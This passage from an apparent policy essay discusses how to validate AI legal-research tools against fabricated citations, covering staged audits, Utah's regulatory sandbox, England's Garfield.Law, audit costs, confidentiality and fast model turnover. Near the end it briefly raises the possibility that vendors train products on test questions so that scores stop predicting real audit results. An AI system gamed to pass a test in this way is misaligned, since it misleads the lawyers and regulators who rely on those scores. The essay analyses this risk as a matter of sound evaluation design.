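4. Any fabricated authority in a filed brief, or a new version of the model, sends the firm back to stage 2.

At 20 citations per brief, stage 2 covers 3,000 citations. If none had errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be somewhat above 0.1% because of clustering, but this would still be much better evidence than most firms have. The firm would also need hard stops for situations such as a deadline about to expire or a question on which the tool finds no authority.

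Tools that serve the public without a lawyer need a regulator to run the stages. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) describes a scheme for new kinds of legal provider that Utah's Supreme Court has had since 2020. Software that gives legal help with little or no lawyer involvement falls into the scheme's highest risk level. Two independent lawyers assess the service before launch, and an audit follows once the provider has closed 20 to 30 files. After at least a year and 150 completed services, the provider can apply for a licence, under which reports are due every six months instead of monthly.

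The scheme has hardly tried this on software working alone. According to IAALS, providers had delivered 76,216 services by January 2024, but none at the highest level, where the only authorised provider withdrew without launching. An audit that found no problems in 20 files would also be weak evidence, since up to 14% of the provider's files could still be bad.

England has been more cautious with Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts. The solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised it on the condition that the system does not propose case law. This removes almost all risk of invented precedents, but it also limits the tool to work that doesn't need case law. Clients approve every step, and named solicitors are accountable for the system's output. The firm's founder, Philip Young, began by checking every document himself and planned to move to "risk-based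 sampling", according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

### Who would pay, and what stays confidential

In Utah's legal scheme, the provider pays $2,000 for its own audit, all of which goes to the auditors. This creates a conflict of interest, which the regulator reduces by choosing the auditors and hiding the provider's name from them. The low fee is a bigger problem. If two auditors each read 20 files, they get $50 per file, which pays for 15 minutes at $200 an hour. That may be enough for a simple form but not for a brief with 20 citations.

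Malpractice insurers might be better placed to pay for larger studies, since they bear some of the cost of lawyers' mistakes and could offer lower premiums to firms that share their results. The regulator also needs its own budget. People who ran Utah's scheme told IAALS that limited resources caused delays, and both they and the providers complained about the reporting requirements.

Confidentiality mostly restricts access to work done before filing. Anyone can read a public brief, but the prompts, the tool's draft and the lawyer's corrections usually contain a client's confidential information. Outsiders can therefore count the errors that reached the court but not the ones a lawyer caught, and they need both counts to know whether a clean brief came from a good tool or a careful lawyer.

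Utah's legal scheme has the provider remove details that identify clients before its audits. Redaction works well for a standard lease dispute but badly for a draft brief in a public lawsuit, because anyone can find the case by searching for its facts. In those cases the firm could do the counting itself and report only totals, while an outside lawyer bound by the same duty of confidence checks a random sample. Closed cases whose clients have agreed to take part would be easier to use, but they may not be typical.

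### Cost, new models and the duty to verify

Careful testing is expensive. If a lawyer takes ten minutes to read each authority, checking 3,000 citations takes 500 hours, or $100,000 at $200 an hour. The validation study, with 370 briefs for each of six tools, would require checking about 44,000 citations and cost roughly $1.5 million. No small firm could pay that, and small firms account for most of the lawyers in the published cases. Large vendors have enough money to fund the study, since Thomson Reuters spent $650 million on Casetext alone. A shared study would cost far less than having every firm repeat the work.

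Rapid model releases are a more serious objection. Kelly and colleagues' results appeared about four months after the team finished collecting its questions, and 16 of the 18 models tested came out in that time. New versions can also behave very differently. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on the strict consistency measure, and Fable 5.2 scored 74%. After a year of audits, every tool in the study would probably run on a different model.

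The audits would still be useful if they showed that the test ranks tools correctly, because anyone can rerun the test on a new model in a few days. The test might later stop ranking them correctly, for instance if vendors trained their products on similar questions. Kelly and colleagues keep about four-fifths of their problems private to make such training harder. A legal test would also need hidden questions, and a smaller round of audits every year or so to check that its scores still predict audit results.

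A product's error rate matters even though lawyers must check every authority anyway. No test result should excuse anyone from reading a case before citing it, but lawyers miss things, as Butler Snow's did. A firm also has to decide how much time to allow for checking, and it can't do that sensibly without some idea of the error rate.

A stronger version of this objection is that a good test result could make lawyers careless. If a tool cut its fabrication rate from 1% to 0.2%, but lawyers then missed half of the false citations instead of a tenth, the same number would reach the court as before. Detecting this would require an audit of the filed briefs, because a test of the tool alone would show a fivefold improvement.
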